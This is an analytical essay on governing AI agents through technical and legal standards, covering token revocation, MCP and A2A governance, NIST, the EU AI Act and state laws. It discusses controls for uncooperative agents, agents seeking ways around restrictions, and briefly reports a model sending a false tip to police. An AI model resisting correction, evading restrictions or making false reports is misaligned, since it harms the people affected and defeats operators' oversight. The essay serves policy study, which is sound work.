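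Whether a rule can stop an uncooperative agent depends on who enforces it. The railway can refuse a revoked token whether or not the agent cooperates. Hardt's rule that an agent must stop work when its mission ends relies on the agent, or the program around it, to obey. Hood (2026) added a command to the Agent Transfer Protocol for suspending a session. This could stop an uncooperative agent if a gateway enforced it, but not if the agent had to carry it out itself.

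Even a refusal by the railway may come late, because a revoked token can keep working until it expires. Revocation may also fail to reach agents further along a chain of delegation. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who granted it.

Given these difficulties, a standard could often set a better requirement by giving a related duty to the company that runs the agent, or to the service the agent contacts, instead of telling the agent how to behave.

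| Requirement on the agent | A version that someone can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do not resist correction | The operator can cut off the agent's access to all listed services within five minutes, without its cooperation | Harm before the cut-off, and access by routes not on the list |
| Do not deceive the user | Approval requests show the price and terms that the seller supplied | Anything else the agent tells the user |
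| Get confirmation before a risky act | The authorization server refuses non-refundable purchases without a recorded approval | Risky acts that nobody put on the list |
| Disclose that you are an AI | The operator's mail server labels every message the agent sends | Messages sent through other accounts |

A company could run a drill in which staff revoke an agent's access and measure how long each service continues to accept its requests. The drill would work equally well whether or not the agent was aligned. However, it would not detect that a model was beginning to look for ways around its restrictions, so the company would still need to evaluate the model.

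A standard could help communicate the results of such evaluations without defining good behaviour. A credential might record which model a laboratory tested, which test it used, when, and with what result. The IETF or W3C would define the fields, and people who study models would design the test. The result would have to expire when the developer changed the model, but an AIMS identifier wouldn't reveal that change. The testers would also have to agree on what each result means, something carriers never did for STIR/SHAKEN's highest level of attestation.

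### Could compliance make people less careful?

A manager choosing an agent for an accounts department may take compliance with an IETF specification as evidence that the agent is safe. Compliance with AIMS, for example, would mean that the agent has an identifier, short-lived credentials, logs and a policy, but not that the policy is sensible or that the model resists misleading instructions. A manager who assumes otherwise might give the agent more authority than they would give one that complied with no specification.

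Chan and colleagues describe a label that had this kind of problem. TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't carry out the checks it advertised. They also cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with the company's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. One explanation is that dishonest sites gain more from a badge than sites people already trust do, so they are more likely to seek one that is easy to get.

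An agent certificate could attract the same kind of company. Checks by users can also fail, because people tend to trust automated systems too readily, and they ignore warnings that appear too often. Rollbacks may also make developers and users less careful, because someone else bears much of the cost of undoing a mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay for this protection through insurance that leaves them to cover part of each loss.

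The standards are still useful. An agent that follows AIMS is easier to identify, restrict and investigate than one with a static key and no logs, and people who understand this can use the label sensibly. The risk is that others will treat evidence about an agent's access as evidence about how it behaves.

Clearer documents would reduce that risk. Bradner asks authors to explain what could happen if implementers ignore a security requirement, because most implementers did not take part in the discussions behind it. Authors could also explain what could still go wrong when implementers follow every requirement, as Meunier and Major do when they write that a valid signature doesn't show that an agent is benign. A certificate could name the test, the tester and the date, so that readers know what "safe" meant.

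Researchers could also repeat Edelman's comparison for agents. If certified agents caused as many incidents as uncertified ones doing similar work, buyers would know that the certificate is no reason to give an agent extra authority. Companies currently disclose too few incidents for a reliable comparison.

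## What makes companies follow a voluntary standard?

Few companies will follow a standard, or report how well it works, unless someone they depend on insists. Ana's travel agent depends on access to websites, software libraries maintained by other people, paying customers, and legal permission to operate. Whoever provides each of these can enforce a standard, but some providers can check much more than others.

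### Refusing the connection

A service that agents need can put pressure on agent companies fastest. The railway, or Cloudflare on its behalf, could reject every automated request without a valid Web Bot Auth signature. If enough large sites did this, agent companies would probably start signing their requests within weeks. The main difficulty would be recognising unsigned agents that pass for human visitors.

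The maker of an operating system has similar power. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the protocol that its built-in assistant, Celia, uses to communicate with the agents inside HarmonyOS apps. Developers who want Celia to hand tasks to their apps therefore have to support A2A.

A website can check only what is visible when an agent connects. An app store has more control because it reviews software before listing it and can remove it after complaints. But a reviewer who tries an agent for an hour may not see how it behaves after reading a misleading web page.

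### Code that everyone reuses

Most developers install a library instead of implementing a protocol themselves. If the library checks that each token was issued for the right service, every product that uses it makes the same check, whether or not the developer has read the standard. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms for agents. The people who maintain the libraries and the cloud companies that choose which version to offer can therefore influence whether products follow the standard.

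Shared code can also limit what happens inside an agent's own system, which a website's operator can't observe. Docker containers package a program so that it runs separately from the rest of a computer. According to an article listed by the Agentic AI Foundation, Docker's latest specification for agents puts their permissions inside the container image, so a developer who runs the image gets the limits along with the program.

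Defaults work best on developers who are busy or indifferent. A determined developer can change the code, as MCP's open-source licence expressly allows, but defaults could still prevent many mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, reports in its August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that people commonly give agents their own passwords. It expects consumers to keep doing this unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

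### Tests and certificates

A conformance test checks whether a product does what a specification requires. The Model Context Protocol guidelines call for a test scenario for every standards-track change that has "observable protocol behavior". These tests therefore cover messages, not the model's decisions.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards built on OAuth, has run a certification programme since 2015. Companies run its tests on their own software and publish the results. Brazil's open banking system requires participants to pass the tests for FAPI, the high-security OAuth profile, so a regulator backs those tests there. The foundation's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In a reply to NIST, OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a community group on AI and identity that published a white paper in October 2025. One of its subgroups now catalogues the risks that arise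 when agents expect more detailed answers than identity systems can give.

Other certificates cover the company instead of the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the organisation assesses risks. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, eighteen months before one of its models sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The false tip doesn't show that the auditor made a mistake, because the certificate doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will behave well.

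Whoever owns the test decides what it covers, but it has little force until buyers or regulators ask for the result.

### What a large customer can demand

A buyer can write almost any requirement into a contract, including practices that can't be seen from outside the supplier. A bank could require its supplier to keep the AIMS logs, run certain evaluations on the model and report incidents within three days. Visa and Wells Fargo joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, and suppliers would find it hard to ignore customers of that size. Ana can't negotiate a contract for her travel agent, but she might benefit from such requirements if the company that makes it sells everyone the same product.

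Governments are among the largest buyers. US federal agencies must already apply security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST has proposed "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to single-agent and multi-agent systems. Once these are finished, agencies could require suppliers to follow them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but frequently influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect.

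The European Commission approves certain Internet specifications so that European public buyers can cite them in tenders. It approved DNSSEC in 2014, but few domains use DNSSEC correctly today, so approval evidently has little effect if buyers don't ask for the standard.

### Who controls MCP and A2A

Whether companies follow a voluntary standard depends a lot on who writes the protocols that agents already use. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the two main ones, MCP and A2A. It began on 9 December 2025 with Anthropic's MCP, Block's software agent goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation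 on 17 August 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 members in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Members' fees depend on their tier, and the eight founding members in the top tier include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. A governing board sets the strategy and has appointed a technical committee.

Membership doesn't buy a vote on MCP's specification. The project's Model Context Protocol governance page states that its seats belong to individuals, not to their employers, and have no term limit. A significant change goes through these steps:

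1. Someone writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this process in July 2025 and opened it to anyone.
2. A working group lead or a core maintainer sponsors it. The lead can close a proposal that doesn't fit the group's roadmap, but must record the reasons, and the author can appeal to the core maintainers.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, decide whether to accept it.
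4. The author adds the final text, a working implementation and, where needed, the conformance test.

Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the core maintainers. One core maintainer is Paul Carleton, the Anthropic engineer who proposed that hosting platforms vouch for their agents. Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to these rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must support it, with approval from the Linux Foundation's side.

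An IETF participant who loses an argument can appeal to people outside the working group. MCP's lead maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public, but their technical decisions can't be appealed to anyone higher. In return, the project moves quickly. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 32 final proposals and four more accepted ones by May 2026. However, the gaps between the protocol's last four versions have grown from three months to five and then eight. Testing can be brief. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) announced a 14-day trial period for the November 2025 version.

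Some developers thought the foundation came too soon. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) said MCP was "barely a year old" and too turbulent, and added that such foundations earn money from events, courses and certifications.

When A2A joined the Linux Foundation, its steering committee consisted of representatives from the companies that backed it, so employers had a more formal role than they do in MCP. A2A's first stable version appeared in March 2026, eleven months after the launch, and added signed "agent cards", the descriptions that agents publish about themselves.

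The IETF can't direct either project, as the chairs of the Vienna session said at the start, according to the IETF minutes. Krishnan relied on people who take part in both places to keep the work aligned. An IETF requirement would therefore reach most MCP users only if MCP's maintainers accepted it too.

### NIST, ISO and the ITU

NIST cannot make companies follow its advice on agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, offers voluntary guidelines, supports open protocols, funds research and aims to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), with questions as basic as how AI agents differ from other software agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according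 to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

Nine months later, the project was still collecting comments. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describes a demonstration only as a possibility. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

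NIST has mostly strengthened other bodies' work so far. Its August post recommends OAuth and SPIFFE to companies that deploy agents and presents WIMSE as an emerging addition. It finished its guidance on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026), and in October it published a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST also tests models and has asked for comments on how to evaluate the extra ability that AI gives people (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Few bodies work on both identity and model evaluation, so NIST could eventually be a good place to connect them.

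ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Countries take part through their national standards organisations, and each has one vote. The committee can therefore claim wide international support for its standards, but engineers from a small company have to join a national group before they can take part, and readers usually have to buy the standards.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency in which governments have formal seats and companies and universities can pay to take part. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary until a country makes them law. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged the agentproto proponents to build on ITU work and not to redefine identity terms that other bodies were already dealing with.

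| Venue | Speed | Who can take part | Who has control | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Three years or more from first draft to RFC | Anyone | Working groups by rough consensus; IESG approves | None unless a law or contract cites the RFC |
| W3C | More than three years for WebAuthn | Members and invited experts; anyone in community groups | Working groups, staff and paying members | None unless cited |
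| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP: a version every three to eight months | Anyone can propose changes to MCP | MCP: two lead maintainers have the final say | None; force comes from use |
| OpenID Foundation | 60-day review before a final vote; drafting takes longer | Anyone who signs its contribution agreement | Working groups, then a vote of members | Some open banking rules require its profiles |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Usually 18 to 36 months | Experts chosen by national bodies | National bodies, one vote each | None unless cited; Europe can adopt its standards |
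| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Requested in May 2023, due April 2025, late | Experts chosen by European national bodies | National bodies; European Commission checks the result | Can give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
| ITU | About two months to approve a finished text | Governments and paying members | Member states and sector members, mostly by consensus | None until a country adopts it |
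| NIST | Agent identity project still taking comments after nine months | Anyone can comment | The agency | Voluntary for companies; some guidance binds federal agencies |

### How the EU gives a standard legal weight

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems and leaves many of the details to standards. An agent that screens job applications would normally be high-risk, but Ana's travel agent would not. For instance, the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it, but a company also needs to know how quickly the system must stop and what the person overseeing it must be able to see.

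The European Commission requests a harmonised standard from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee is JTC 21. National bodies vote on the text. The Commission then assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the company if they have evidence that its system falls short.

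The standard remains voluntary, since a company may meet the law in another way. But a company that does so has to show that its own method is good enough, which costs money and is less certain. For some biometric systems, following harmonised standards also lets a company assess itself instead of paying an outside body.

An RFC can't do this by itself, because only the recognised European organisations can produce harmonised standards. They could base one on an RFC, but a standard for hiring systems would mostly cover risk management, human oversight and other matters the IETF has left out.

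The standards are late; the Commission wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 couldn't simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because it focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a text that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. Apparently none of the standards had a reference in the Official Journal by early December 2026.

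The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the delay led to an amendment that postponed them. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, with a latest date in case they never arrived. The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, used fixed dates instead. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

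The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

### Do American state laws cite a standard?

Congress required telephone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN by name. The state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are much less specific.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe in it how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify which ones, so a developer could choose ISO/IEC 42001, a NIST document or something else. However, the developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If it stated in its framework that it follows the AIMS draft when running agents internally, ignoring the draft could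 violate state law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it appears to contain the same general reference to standards. Illinois's SB 315 isn't known to name a technical standard either, but its audit requirement creates a stronger need for one. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors need criteria, and if no suitable standard exists by then, they will probably use the company's own framework, which is easier to satisfy if it is vague.

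### Should regulators rely on standards?

Legislators have good reasons to leave technical detail to standards groups. Few legislators could write the rules for signing a web request, and a mistake in a statute might take years to correct. A standards group's engineers would catch some mistakes before they became binding. A company that sells in 40 countries would much rather pass one test than 40, so a shared standard can be followed even where regulators have few staff.

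But the experts mostly work for companies that will have to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half of the JTC 21 members it identified came from companies and consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the imbalance it reported is similar to the one at the IETF's agentproto session.

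That matters most when a technical choice is also a political one. Suppose a hiring agent wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women. An engineer can measure the difference, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a judgment about fairness. Citizens can't vote out a standards committee that judges badly, and they may have to pay to read the standard it writes. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

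Delay also tends to favour the companies, even if nobody acts in bad faith. A disagreement in committee postpones the standard, and legislators who think a law is unworkable without it then postpone the law. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission would lose some of those bodies' expertise, but a slow committee could no longer hold up the law.

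The case for standards is strongest when legislators have decided the outcome and engineers only need to specify how to achieve or measure it, as with Global Privacy Control in California. For agents, a legislature could decide that companies must be able to cut off an agent within five minutes, and leave the message format and the test to a standards body. The legislature should also set a deadline that doesn't move if the standards body is late.

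### Open standards and market power

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that neutral governance protects developers from "a single vendor's product decisions". Mark Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, Independent Stream, 2023) is more cautious, arguing that standards bodies have limited power to stop a few companies from dominating an Internet service.

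XMPP is an open chat protocol that allows people on different services to message one another. Many of the largest services that used it didn't allow this, because connecting to competitors was voluntary and keeping users inside one service was more profitable. With email, anyone may run a server, but dealing with spam has made that so much work that most people leave it to a large provider.

Huawei could use the A2A protocol and still decide which apps its assistant, Celia, contacts. A small company could sign its agent's requests correctly and still find that sites trust only agents from companies they know. If every site also demands certificates and audits, the cost may push developers towards the few platforms that can provide them, much as spam pushed people towards a few large email providers.

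Nottingham still sees uses for standards here, such as making it easier to switch providers and giving regulators something concrete to require. If Ana could move her permissions and purchase records to another agent in a standard format, she could leave one that served her badly. Her current provider has little commercial reason to offer this, so a competition authority might have to require it.
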